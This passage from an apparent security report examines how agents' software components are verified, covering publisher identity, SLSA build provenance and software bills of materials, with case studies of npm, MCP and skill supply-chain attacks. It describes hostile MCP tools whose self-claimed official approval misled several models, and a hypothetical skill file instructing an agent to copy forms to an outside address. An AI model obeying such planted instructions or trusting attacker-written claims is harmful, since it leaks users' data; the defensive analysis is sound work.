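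The experiment covers one task and assumes that the hostile server is already connected to the agent. Checking the server's publisher when connecting it might prevent the problem. For cases where both servers are already connected, Anbiaee and colleagues propose adding a verified provider to each tool's description and having the client enforce the match. Claude Sonnet 5's habit of asking the user is safer than guessing, but the user needs to know which server belongs to whom to answer.

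### Publishers who turn hostile

Even a perfect match between a name and its owner doesn't help if the owner is the attacker. The best-known case is XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to the project. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that affected remote logins on some systems. The software engineer Andres Freund discovered it a month later while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer.

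Jia Tan signed the releases with a key that the project recognised. A user who checked the account, the key and the signature would have found all three valid, because Jia Tan was a maintainer. The years of good work were part of the attack and gained the access it needed. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, so the person or group lost little more than the name when the backdoor was discovered.

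The postmark-mcp server was an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark delivery service. Its first fifteen versions worked as advertised. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 started sending a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The same developer had published the earlier versions, so a check that the publisher had not changed would have passed.

Checking the organisation would have worked better. The package used Postmark's name, but the company behind Postmark had not published it. A user who insisted on a publisher verified as Postmark would have rejected even the harmless versions. The same check would not have helped in the XZ case, because the project itself had given Jia Tan the right to publish releases.

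### Publishers whose accounts are stolen

Someone who takes over an account inherits its name, its reputation, any verified badge and the users who approved earlier versions. A good reputation helps users avoid unknown publishers, but it also makes the account more attractive to attackers.

In September 2025, attackers inserted malware into 18 npm packages maintained by Josh Junon, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. They had gained access to his account with an email posing as a message from npm support. A week later, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud searched infected machines for publishing credentials and used them to infect more packages. It affected dozens of maintainer accounts and 195 packages, and released more than 500 malicious versions. Both attacks used the maintainers' real accounts, so the malicious uploads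 appeared to the registry to come from the expected publishers.

GitHub responded by planning to require a second login factor for publishing from a maintainer's own computer and to make certain publishing credentials expire after seven days. These measures make a stolen password less useful, but attackers can also target the maintainer's computer. A Node.js maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland says that unusually polished and persistent strangers sent a direct link to "review software" to install. The same campaign targeted maintainers of several other widely used packages. According to GitHub (2026), attackers who gain control of one package typically look for credentials that give access to others.

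Publisher identity gives users almost no protection in the first hours of such an attack. Banning the account, the usual response to a malicious publisher, would punish the legitimate publisher and could delay the fixed version.

### What identity checks achieve

A publisher's identity still gives a registry someone to hold responsible. A company that sells software has customers to lose and a legal address where it can be reached. Identity also lets a registry or an employer block everything from one publisher at once, without waiting for someone to examine each file.

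The effect on an attacker's costs is easier to overstate. If a new identity costs *c* and the attacker can publish *n* malicious components before losing it, the identity adds only

*c* / *n*

to the cost of each component. In ClawHavoc, *c* was a free account and a week's wait, and *n* reached 677 for the busiest account. Checking company papers would raise *c*. A limit on uploads from new accounts, or a quicker ban, would lower *n*, and honest newcomers would probably find an upload limit easier to live with than a demand for documents.

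The main objection to strict identity checks is that they burden honest newcomers. Open-source projects have long accepted work from people known only by a username, some of whom have good reasons to hide their names, such as a hostile government. Checking legal identities would exclude many of them. It would probably be a smaller obstacle to a well-funded group, which could supply a front company or a person with genuine papers.

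Trusted publishing asks for less personal information, but it requires a build platform that the registry supports. A commenter in Hacker News' *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens* complains that only large companies can become trusted publishers in practice, and quotes PyPI's policy of supporting only build platforms that a reasonable number of its users publish from. A single developer can use trusted publishing through GitHub, so the complaint is partly misplaced, but it does apply to someone who runs a private build server and doesn't want to depend on a large hosting company.

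People may also read a "verified" badge as meaning "safe". They could easily misread "trusted publishing" in the same way, as a judgement on the package, when "trusted" describes how the registry recognised the workflow. In September 2026 the security firm CloudSEK linked a campaign to a compromised npm package that had valid trusted-publishing provenance, according to *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026).

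Models can make this mistake too. In the provider experiment, a hostile tool with an unrelated name, a copied description and compatible inputs fooled only DeepSeek V3. When the description also claimed official approval, four of the five models chose the tool at least occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 42% of trials. The attacker had written that claim, and nobody had verified it. A harness that uses badges should therefore base them on its own checks, display them separately from the publisher's text, and state exactly what it checked, such as "this account controls example.com".

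## Build provenance: how an artifact was made

A maintainer, or anyone who takes over the upload, can publish a file to npm that was not built from the clean code shown on GitHub. Knowing who published the package does not rule this out. Build provenance addresses this gap with an attestation that links the file to a specific revision of the source code and to the system that built it.

### What the attestation records

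SLSA provenance uses the in-toto attestation format, which gives build records, reviews and scan results the same outer layout. A program can therefore check their hashes and signatures in the same way, then apply the rules for each type.

SLSA divides the claim about a build into a build definition, which covers the instructions and inputs, and run details, which cover the system that carried them out. Suppose the Python script in the pdf-processing skill needs a package called formfill, whose maintainers build it with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated workflows. The provenance of one release might contain the following, with invented values and shortened hashes.

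| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | subject | formfill-2.3.0.tar.gz, SHA-256 hash 5e1b… |
| Kind of build | buildType | GitHub Actions workflow |
| Parameters | externalParameters | Repository example-docs/formfill, branch main, workflow file release.yml |
| Source and other inputs | resolvedDependencies | Commit 9a4c… of that repository |
| Builder | builder | GitHub's own hosted machines |

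To rely on this record, a user has to compare it with expectations formed beforehand. Write *B* for the builders the user accepts, *S* for the genuine source repository and *P* for the acceptable parameters, such as a release from the main branch. For a file *a*,

accept(*a*) ⇔ valid signature ∧ H(*a*) = subject ∧ builder ∈ *B* ∧ source = *S* ∧ parameters ∈ *P*

The attestation cannot supply *B*, *S* or *P*. A user who checks only the signature and the hash learns that some builder made this file from some source, but an attacker can easily produce malware that passes the same checks.

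### Build Levels 1 to 3

SLSA grades build provenance by how hard it is to falsify. Its Build track defines three levels, plus Level 0 for software that meets none of them.

| Level | What it requires | What forging the record takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Editing the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
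| 3 | A platform that also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Exploiting a flaw that most attackers could not |

Level 1 mainly catches mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the public repository. Level 2 protects the package after the build, because any change to the file breaks its match with the signed hash. Level 3 adds protection during the build.

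Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the code a build runs is kept away from the credential that signs the provenance. This code includes the project's own scripts and code from the packages it uses. At Level 2 it may run in the same environment as the credential, so users have to trust every developer who can influence the build. At Level 3 they trust the platform to keep the code and the credential apart.

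Under SLSA's guidance, a security engineer examines a build platform, decides which SLSA level it reaches, and trusts its signing key up to that level. Programs can then check thousands of artifacts automatically. But a signature cannot establish the level, so two users who assess the same platform differently will assign different levels to the same attestation.

### Source code, dependencies and summaries

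A perfectly protected build of malicious source code produces a malicious package. SLSA's current version, 1.2, therefore has a separate Source Track for the way code enters a repository. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

- Level 1 requires a version-control system, so that each state of the code has a fixed identifier.
- Level 2 requires an unbroken history of each branch. The service that hosts the code also issues a record of who made each change, when and under which controls.
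- Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches without interruption.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on those branches.

Source Track claims begin at the commit where the organisation switched a rule on, and older code gets no claim. If the organisation switches the rule off for a while, the claims start again from the commit where it switches the rule back on. It may also exempt a trusted bot from two-person review. The Source Track is the more useful half of the standard for a skill that its author publishes straight from the repository folder, because there is no build to record.

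SLSA's draft Dependency Track covers the moment when an organisation takes in someone else's package. For example, a company might allow its agents to install packages only from an internal mirror, which would issue an attestation for each package it admits. At Level 1, the attestation records where the package came from and when it was admitted, and it may be unsigned. Level 2 adds a signature, a successful hash or signature check on the file, and a record of any admission rules the mirror applied. Level 3 adds an entry in a public log and keeps the signing key away from any code in the packages, to guard against worms that steal credentials during installation.

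The draft doesn't require any particular malware scan. Even at Level 3, the attestation may record that the original publisher provides no build provenance. The level therefore measures how the company handles the package and provides little information about the package itself. SLSA is also drafting a Build Environment Track, which would help detect tampering with the machines that run builds.

Few users could check all these records for every package. A trusted party can check an artifact and its attestations against a policy, then sign a verification summary that gives the result and the levels it found. Users who trust that party need only read the summary. An earlier version of the standard also describes how a publisher can use a summary to show that someone verified its software while keeping its build process or suppliers confidential.

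Summaries can also cover an artifact's dependencies. An ordinary build level leaves these out, so a package at Build Level 3 may contain parts at Level 0. SLSA's *Verification summary* has one field for the artifact's levels and another for the levels of everything it depends on.

SLSA (2025) gives an example in which a summary for one commit of a Sigstore library records a pass at Source Level 3, and GitHub Actions then generates build provenance for the next step. The two attestations meet at the commit. If *c* is its hash and *h* is the hash of the package, the chain is

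*c* passed the source policy → *h* was built from *c* → H(file) = *h*

Each link in the chain relies on a different signer. A user who accepts the whole chain trusts the party that judged the source, the platform that ran the build, and the program that compares the hashes.

### What provenance stops

An attacker can register a package called formfill in another registry and hope that someone's installer picks it up. The attacker can build it on GitHub and get valid provenance, but the provenance will name the attacker's repository. A user who requires provenance naming example-docs/formfill will reject the package. According to SLSA, Level 2 is enough for this check.

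The same comparison catches releases that don't match their supposed source. The publisher of the browser extension The Great Suspender distributed a version that wasn't built from the source it pointed to. In the event-stream attack, someone published a malicious version of a small dependency without changing its public code. Provenance would have exposed both discrepancies, and it would have shown that the malicious file in Codecov's storage did not come from the company's normal build.

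Checking provenance requires knowing which repository the artifact should come from. A person who mistypes a package's name, or an agent that picks a plausible one from a search, has no expected repository to check against. SLSA says that it doesn't directly address lookalike names, although a link back to the source can help other defences. Provenance also can't help with remote MCP servers, because the user never receives their programs.

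### TanStack: malicious releases with valid attestations

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. The attackers used the project's own trusted-publishing identity without changing the release workflow.

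Three assumptions failed in turn:

1. **A stranger's proposed change cannot act with the project's authority.** One TanStack workflow ran code from outside proposals with the project's own permissions.
2. **The release job's stored files are clean.** GitHub let workflows share a cache of downloaded packages to save time. The attackers' code wrote to that cache, and the release job later loaded what it had left there.
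3. **Only the publishing step can use the release identity.** The code from the cache took the identity token from the job's memory and published to npm directly.

The resulting attestations correctly named the builder, the repository, the workflow and the main branch. A user who applied the full acceptance rule, with sensible values for *B*, *S* and *P*, would have accepted the malicious packages. GitHub's token supplied the names, but the attackers' code used that token to obtain the signatures, so the attackers chose which files the attestations covered.

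The packages stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them and used any npm credentials they found to infect more packages. SLSA puts the eventual total at more than 170 packages, including some from the language-model company Mistral AI, and calls the attack Mini Shai-Hulud after the 2025 Shai-Hulud worm. The attack also affected Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intrusion reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

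TanStack learned of the malicious releases from outside researchers, who noticed them within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports the project's view that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken tests.

### Did Level 3 fail?

According to SLSA, the packages published in the TanStack attack carried valid attestations, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Several press reports had described the attestations as Level 3, which would mean that the attackers had defeated the standard's highest build level. A Level 3 platform must stop a build from planting files in another build's cache, reaching the platform's signing secrets or influencing a later build. The attack did all three, so a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked it.

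SLSA is right about the definitions, but the reporters' mistake is understandable. The level comes from an assessment of the platform, and a valid signature doesn't show it, so someone who sees "SLSA provenance" beside a package has no simple way to tell which level it deserves.

The claim that Level 3 would have blocked the attack is also correct, but only for the route the attackers took. The faulty workflow would still have run a stranger's code with the project's permissions. SLSA treats that setting as out of scope and acknowledges that attackers can use it in other ways, such as stealing publishing credentials, which may let them attack without the cache.

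Isolation also doesn't protect a build from malicious dependencies. If TanStack had knowingly added a package that later turned malicious, a Level 3 platform would have included it and recorded the build correctly. According to SLSA, isolation makes the platform's observations reliable but doesn't show that the source or build settings were well-intentioned; no SLSA level establishes the producer's intent.

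A project on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by running its build in a shared workflow that someone else maintains. Users then depend on whoever controls that workflow, rather than on each project's developers, to protect the signing identity. This is probably a good trade when a few experts maintain one workflow for thousands of projects, but it also gives attackers a more valuable target.

### Red Hat: the right workflow on the wrong branch

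Three weeks later, on 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of at least 32 packages from Red Hat's cloud services. Unit 42 estimates that the affected packages had about 80,000 downloads a week. The provenance was valid again, but this time the attackers used an employee's GitHub account to start their own builds instead of interfering with another build.

Red Hat protected the main branch of its code, where changes needed a review. The attackers left it alone and put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered had existed for between one second and 73 seconds. npm accepted the releases because its rule for trusted publishing was, in effect,

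accept ⇔ owner = *O* ∧ repository = *R* ∧ workflow filename = *F*

The rule does not specify the branch or the contents of the workflow file, so a new file on a new branch passed as long as it had the expected name. PyPI uses the same model.

Maintainers can close this gap with a GitHub environment, a named set of rules that can restrict releases to protected branches. npm then checks the environment's name, and GitHub enforces the branch restriction. BoostSecurity inferred from the successful releases that Red Hat had not required an environment, but it could not see the settings. Its leading theory, also unconfirmed, is that the attackers got into the account with credentials that malware stole from the employee's computer.

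The provenance recorded the temporary branch in plain text, and the entry remains in Sigstore's public log. This was enough evidence to reject the packages under the acceptance rule for users, since the parameters would have fallen outside any sensible *P*. TanStack's attestations contained no such evidence because they named the correct branch. BoostSecurity objects that the usual check covers the repository but not the branch. It wants verification programs to display the branch and whether it was protected, and registries to let maintainers tie releases to one branch.

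Later that day the attackers added files to ordinary working branches. These files would start a malicious script when someone opened the project in an editor or a coding agent such as Claude Code. The attack exploited the assumption that opening a project only reads its files. Removing the malicious packages from npm left these files in place, and no package provenance check would have applied, because the victim never installs a package.

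### Later compromises

Datadog Security Labs found that source code released for the worm adds Sigstore provenance to infected packages as a disguise.

In July 2026, attackers published compromised npm packages through the trusted-publishing setup of AsyncAPI, a project that develops a format for describing message-based services. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) finds that a vulnerable workflow processed a malicious commit before someone pushed changes as the project's bot, but the records don't show how the attacker obtained the bot's credential. Someone had tested the weakness on 29 April, and a fix proposed on 17 May was still under review at the time of the attack. The case also shows the risk of exempting bots from review, since anyone who controls an exempt bot can avoid review too.

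On 28 August an attacker published ten malicious versions of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a tool for generating web code with about 671,000 downloads a month. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, any GitHub user could start a release by leaving a comment, though the project had assumed that only its maintainers could. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten versions had valid provenance. Benamou's *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (2026) notes that the attack came about a day after arrests in Australia of the people behind TeamPCP, the group linked to the earlier attacks. The attack used the same kit as the earlier ones, so it may have come from a remaining member or from someone who had copied the code.

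On 9 September, someone with access to the maintainer's account changed the release workflow of dforge-mcp, an MCP server, and published a malicious version, which remained the latest for about 36 minutes. Mascellino reports that the provenance recorded the attacker's own commit on the main branch. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub, npm or the package, only authorised actions by someone using a stolen credential. It said provenance attests to where a file was built, "not whether its source was honest".

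### Which remedies would have helped

The proposed remedies address different failures. The table compares them on three of the attacks. SLSA assessed isolation against the TanStack attack, and BoostSecurity assessed the branch check and staged publishing against the Red Hat attack. The other entries are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Remedy | TanStack | Red Hat | dforge-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
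| Require provenance from the expected repository | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Also require the release branch | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |
| Build Level 3 isolation | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Two-person review of each released commit | No effect | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Rebuild from the commit named in the provenance | Exposes it, if builds are reproducible | Probably no effect | Probably no effect |
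| Staged publishing with a second login factor | Holds the release | Holds the release | Probably holds the release |

**Isolated builders.** Separate caches address a weakness that attackers have exploited more than once. In an earlier attack on the Python package Ultralytics, an attacker also used a shared cache to reach the release job, and two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner were published on PyPI. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) points out that GitHub had warned about the underlying combination of settings in its documentation since 2021 but left it available. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the risky setting, turned off its caches and pinned every outside action (a reusable workflow step) to an exact version. Builds take longer without caches because each one has to fetch its packages again.

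**Source attestations.** A user who required both build provenance and a Source Level 4 summary would have rejected Red Hat's malicious packages, because nobody had reviewed the commits on the temporary branches. It would not have helped with TanStack, where the released commit was genuine and the malicious code arrived through the cache. The requirement also excludes the many projects whose only maintainer has no second trusted person to review commits. BoostSecurity still sees some value in making a lone maintainer release from a protected branch, because this would force an attacker to work more slowly and visibly.

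**Alerts on failed runs.** Both TanStack workflow runs that released malicious packages ended in failure. Standard provenance tools don't check whether a run failed, and SLSA argues that an alert on any release from a failed run would have detected the attack within minutes. Such an alert takes little effort and is worth having, but it would have worked here only because the malware broke the tests, which the next attacker can avoid. It would also have come after the packages were public. Outside researchers detected the attack in only about 20 minutes, so the time saved would have depended mostly on how quickly TanStack and npm could withdraw the packages. TanStack could not unpublish versions that other packages already depended on, and had to ask npm's security team to remove those files.

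**Independent rebuilding.** A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, with the same tools and settings, gets exactly the same file. Two parties can then compare hashes:

H(original package) = H(rebuilt package)

A rebuilder is an independent party that repeats builds on its own machines. A clean rebuild of a TanStack release would have lacked the code from the poisoned cache, so its hash would have differed from the published release's. Users can also install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, which protects them from a compromise of the project's build system even when the build isn't reproducible. In that case they have to trust the rebuilder.

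Rebuilding checks that a package matches its source, so it does little against an attacker who has changed the source. A rebuilder that started from the attacker's commit in dforge-mcp would presumably have produced the same malicious package. Many ordinary builds also vary slightly, for instance by recording the current time, and a harmless difference looks like a poisoned build until someone investigates. Rebuilding also takes time, and some of these malicious versions were available for less than an hour, so users who install a new version immediately won't have the result.

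GitHub runs many of the builds and owns npm, so it can change the defaults that projects use. In June 2026, it stopped workflows with untrusted triggers from writing to the shared cache, which closed the route the TanStack attackers took from an outside pull request to the release job. This is probably the most valuable of the year's changes because it requires no action from maintainers.

On 18 June, GitHub (2026) released a new version of the standard step that fetches a project's code. The new version refuses common unsafe requests to fetch strangers' code, and GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for 16 July. Projects that name only a major version receive the change automatically, but those that fix an exact version, as security advice usually recommends, presumably have to update it themselves. Maintainers can also opt out. The change did not prevent the August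 attack, in which a comment started the release job and the job fetched and ran the attacker's code.

Staged publishing, available on npm since May 2026, holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity says staged publishing would have stopped the automated releases at Red Hat. It could also have stopped the TanStack releases, unless a maintainer approved them out of habit. Its main weakness is that it is optional and only maintainers can switch it on. GitHub's list of 2026 changes includes new ways to restrict who may start a workflow, but no default rule requiring npm to check the branch.

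GitHub has also announced that npm 12 will not run packages' install scripts unless the user approves them. This would interrupt worms like Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread as soon as someone installs an infected package. It would not stop malicious code that runs after installation, and agents often run what they install. The malicious code in dforge-mcp, for example, started only when someone launched the MCP server.

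## Bills of materials: what a component contains

Build provenance connects a package to its source code and build system. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the parts inside a program, so when researchers announce a flaw in a common library, users can check whether the programs they run contain it. The idea comes from manufacturing, and according to *TAIBOM* (2025), a US government agency formalised it for software in 2018.

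### What the list records

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most recent official description, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, with 17 partner agencies on 29 July 2026. Suppose formfill, the package behind the pdf-processing skill, uses a library called pdfcore. The pdfcore entry in formfill's SBOM might contain the following, with invented values.

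| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name and version | pdfcore 4.1.0 |
| Producer | The pdfcore project |
| Identifier | A standard string giving the registry, name and version |
| Hash | SHA-256, 71ad… |
| Licence | MIT |
| Relationship | formfill 2.3.0 includes pdfcore 4.1.0 |

Other fields describe the list itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool. Authors who don't fill in a field should say whether they don't know the information or are withholding it.

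Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey of 334 organisations by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 44% used CycloneDX and 29% used SPDX. The rest used a proprietary format or no standard format. Both open formats can also describe AI models. According to *Minimum Elements*, a field mapping that a developer posted on GitHub, CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component with a model card attached, and a dataset as a component of type "data". SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0.

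### Source, build and finished artifact

A tool that works from source code reads the files where developers declare their dependencies. The files for formfill might specify pdfcore 4.0 or later, in which case the tool can't determine the exact version unless the project also has a lockfile. A tool that runs during the build can record the version the build system fetched. A tool that runs after the build can search the finished file for embedded metadata, recognisable text and other traces of known libraries, but it may miss a library that left few traces.

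These lists can differ even if every tool works correctly. A testing library may appear in the source list but never reach users. Code that enters during the build won't appear in the source list. For example, an SBOM made from TanStack's released commit would not have shown the code from the poisoned cache. CISA therefore wants each SBOM to state whether its author made it before, during or after the build.

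When a skill is published straight from its folder, a tool can list only what the folder contains and declares. That list will soon be out of date if a script names a package without a version, as in SafeDep's demonstration.

### From an announced flaw to the affected agents

Suppose a company runs three agents, and researchers announce a serious flaw in pdfcore 4.1.0.

| Agent | What it loads | What that depends on | Affected |
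|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | pdf-processing skill | formfill 2.3.0, which includes pdfcore 4.1.0 | Yes |
| Personnel | Local MCP server for searching the archive | pdfcore 4.1.0 | Yes |
| Research | Skill for summarising web pages | htmltext 1.8 | No |

Nobody at the company chose pdfcore, and its staff may never have heard of it. With an inventory, a program can start from pdfcore and follow the dependencies backwards. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, defines this search for skills. If *I* is the set of installed items, *V* is the set of versions with known flaws, and *x* ⇝ *v* means that *x* depends on *v* directly or through other items, then

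Affected(*I*, *V*) = { *x* ∈ *I* \ *V* : *x* ⇝ *v* for some *v* ∈ *V* }

Applied to the whole table, the search returns formfill, the PDF skill, the MCP server and two agents.

SBOMs for individual components cover only part of this chain, because the company also has to know which agents use which components. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a way to determine this from the agents' source code. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a record of each run that distinguishes the skills the agent activated from those that were only installed. After an incident, investigators could use these records to find the runs that involved a bad skill, instead of suspecting every agent that had access to it.

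A bill of materials may list a library with a flaw that an attacker can't reach, because the component never uses that part of the library. Suppliers can publish a separate advisory that states whether their product is vulnerable. In ENISA's survey, 76% of respondents rated such statements as important or critical.

### Bills of materials for skills

Bhardwaj's proposed Agent Skill Bill of Materials extends this inventory to skills. It uses the CycloneDX format and records five kinds of information about each installed skill:

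- its name, version, format and content hash;
- its declared permissions, such as access to files or the network;
- the exact versions of the skills it depends on;
- trust metadata, made up of a score, a level and information about provenance;
- known vulnerabilities and the findings of any analysis.

The permissions are probably the most useful addition, because a company could search for every skill that asks for network access as easily as it searches for a flawed library. But a dishonest author can leave a permission out, so Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, compares the declared permissions with those it infers from the skill's code and commands. In a test on 540 skills, half of them malicious, it raised no false alarms, but its reported scores imply that it missed 20 of the 270 malicious ones, so a skill whose entry has no findings may still be malicious.

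Unlike the other entries, the trust score depends on how the tool's designer weighted the evidence. Anyone with the files can recompute a hash, for example, and get the same answer.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines a broader Agent Bill of Materials that would also list system prompts, the starting contents of an agent's memory and connected MCP servers. This bill of materials is still a concept, with no ratified standard or prototype.

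### Authentic, complete and safe

A signed SBOM involves three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence, though it can easily give the impression that someone has vouched for the component. Let *L* be the set of listed parts and *C* the set of parts the component actually contains.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The list is authentic | The named author issued exactly this list | A valid signature on the SBOM |
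| The list is complete | *C* ⊆ *L* | An independent analysis of the files |
| The listed items are safe | No item in *L* will cause harm in this use | Review and testing of the items |

A signature on a bill of materials supports only the claim that the document is authentic. CISA lists a signature among its minimum elements but treats accuracy and completeness as out of scope, and it suggests that recipients use other tools to look for unlisted components.

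Completeness matters most when a search finds nothing. CISA says that recipients should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. For a flawed component *v*, that reasoning is

*v* ∉ *L* and *C* ⊆ *L*, therefore *v* ∉ *C*

If the list may be incomplete, an empty search result shows only that nobody listed the component.

### How accurate SBOMs are

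Recent measurements give little support to the claim in CISA's document that data quality has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect SBOMs to be accurate. The document makes this claim when explaining one of its changes.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested three widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same JavaScript and Rust projects and compared their results with a reference based on lockfiles. The tools disagreed substantially about which dependencies the projects had. For projects without a lockfile, the disagreement was worse or the SBOM was empty. No tool filled in the mandatory supplier field. The paper attributes the disagreement to current standards, which don't define precisely which dependencies to list, so each tool's developers decide for themselves.

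*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool it covers scored below 20% accuracy on suppliers and licences. The low scores are partly due to the projects themselves, since 74.4% of the dependencies detected in their repositories had no explicit version.

*Beyond Compliance* (2026), a large study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, explains why missing versions make flaws harder to find. If an entry gives only "pdfcore 4.0 or later", a program looking for version 4.1.0 must either flag every such entry, including harmless ones, or ignore them all. Microsoft's SBOM tool gave more complete versions but covered fewer dependencies, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem.

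These results may even overstate how well the tools perform. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) points out that researchers have no shared definition of a component, and criticises an earlier evaluation method that counted only what package managers list. Code that a developer copies by hand from another project appears in neither the tool's output nor the reference, so missing it doesn't lower the tool's score. A reference based on lockfiles probably has the same gap.

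### How many organisations use them

In ENISA's survey in late 2025, 78% of responding organisations had started to adopt SBOMs, but only 9% had a mature, fully automated process. When they bought off-the-shelf software, 39% said they never received an SBOM with it, another 39% said they rarely did and 2% said they always did. Organisations that receive SBOMs often get less detail than they want: 24% needed lists covering every level of dependency, while 14% received them. Making a list highly complete was quite or extremely difficult for 62%.

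About two thirds of the respondents were large organisations, and EU law will directly affect more than 80% of them. So the figures probably overstate adoption elsewhere, particularly among individuals who publish skills in their spare time.

### Four difficult cases

An SBOM would have correctly listed the name and version of the malicious postmark-mcp server release that copied users' emails. Until someone discovered the copying, the entry would have looked like any other. Afterwards, a company could have used the SBOM to find every affected agent within minutes and stop the copying, but not to recover the emails already sent. With the TanStack malware, which stole passwords, an SBOM would mainly have helped the company identify which passwords to replace.

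Searching an SBOM won't find a dependency that the SBOM doesn't list. CISA recommends that SBOM authors list copied code as if it were a separate version of the original project, but this works only if they know about the copying and want to disclose it. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites research showing that some SBOM tools misread project files in ways that could let an attacker manipulate the list. The publisher might then sign the faulty SBOM in good faith, and the signature would be valid.

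The operator of a remote tool can supply an SBOM, but the user has no files to compare it with. CISA acknowledges that SBOMs are harder to use for online services because these change often, and suggests that operators could automatically supply up-to-date snapshots. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes listing what an MCP server presents to the agent, including tool names, descriptions, input formats and high-risk parameters. As with hashed tool descriptions, comparing two such lists would reveal a change to the interface but not to the program behind it.

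The hardest case is a skill whose harmful part is a sentence. Suppose SKILL.md in the PDF skill contains an instruction to send a copy of each completed form to an outside address. CISA's rules allow an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, although authors may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A compliant SBOM could therefore list the Python script and its packages without mentioning SKILL.md. If it did include the file, the entry would give a name and perhaps a hash, neither of which would reveal the instruction. Bhardwaj's format always includes a hash of the skill's content, but SkillFortify's guarantees explicitly exclude how a model interprets natural-language instructions. If the list of permissions didn't include network access and the harness enforced that limit, the harness would block the transfer regardless of the instruction.

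### Legal duties and official guidance

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for software and connected devices they place on the EU market (official text, EUR-Lex). Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers older products too. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that manufacturers have 24 hours to report, which gives them a practical reason to keep an inventory before the SBOM requirement takes effect. The European Commission's guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, isn't binding.

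According to ENISA, the SBOM must use a common machine-readable format, stay up to date throughout the product's life and cover at least the top-level dependencies. So a company selling the invoices agent could arguably comply by listing the PDF skill without formfill or pdfcore, and a customer who searched the SBOM for pdfcore would find nothing. The manufacturer must give the SBOM to market surveillance authorities on a reasoned request but doesn't have to publish it, so a company that wants SBOMs for its agents' components will usually have to ask for them in its contracts. Only 10% of ENISA's respondents had made SBOMs mandatory for suppliers.

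Breaking the Act's essential requirements, which include the SBOM duty, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect or incomplete information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover. *Mind the Gap* warns that publishers will rely on the tools it tested and will be unable to tell when a tool's omissions put them in breach.

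CISA's document creates no new requirements. It advises organisations to ask for SBOMs that cover every component, including indirect dependencies, whereas the 2021 US guidance called for only top-level components. CISA's document adds no fields for AI and refers readers to guidance the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published on 12 May.

The G7 guidance is also voluntary. It adds AI-specific information to an ordinary SBOM and groups it into seven clusters: the SBOM's own metadata, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. A model's entry would include a hash of its weights, its training methods and any earlier model it was derived from. The system cluster covers data flows to outside services and between agents, but no cluster has a separate element for prompts, skills or tool descriptions. The group considered recording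 how much a system can decide on its own, which would help in judging the damage a compromised agent could do. It left this out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements.

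## From verified origin to safe behaviour: the argument step by step

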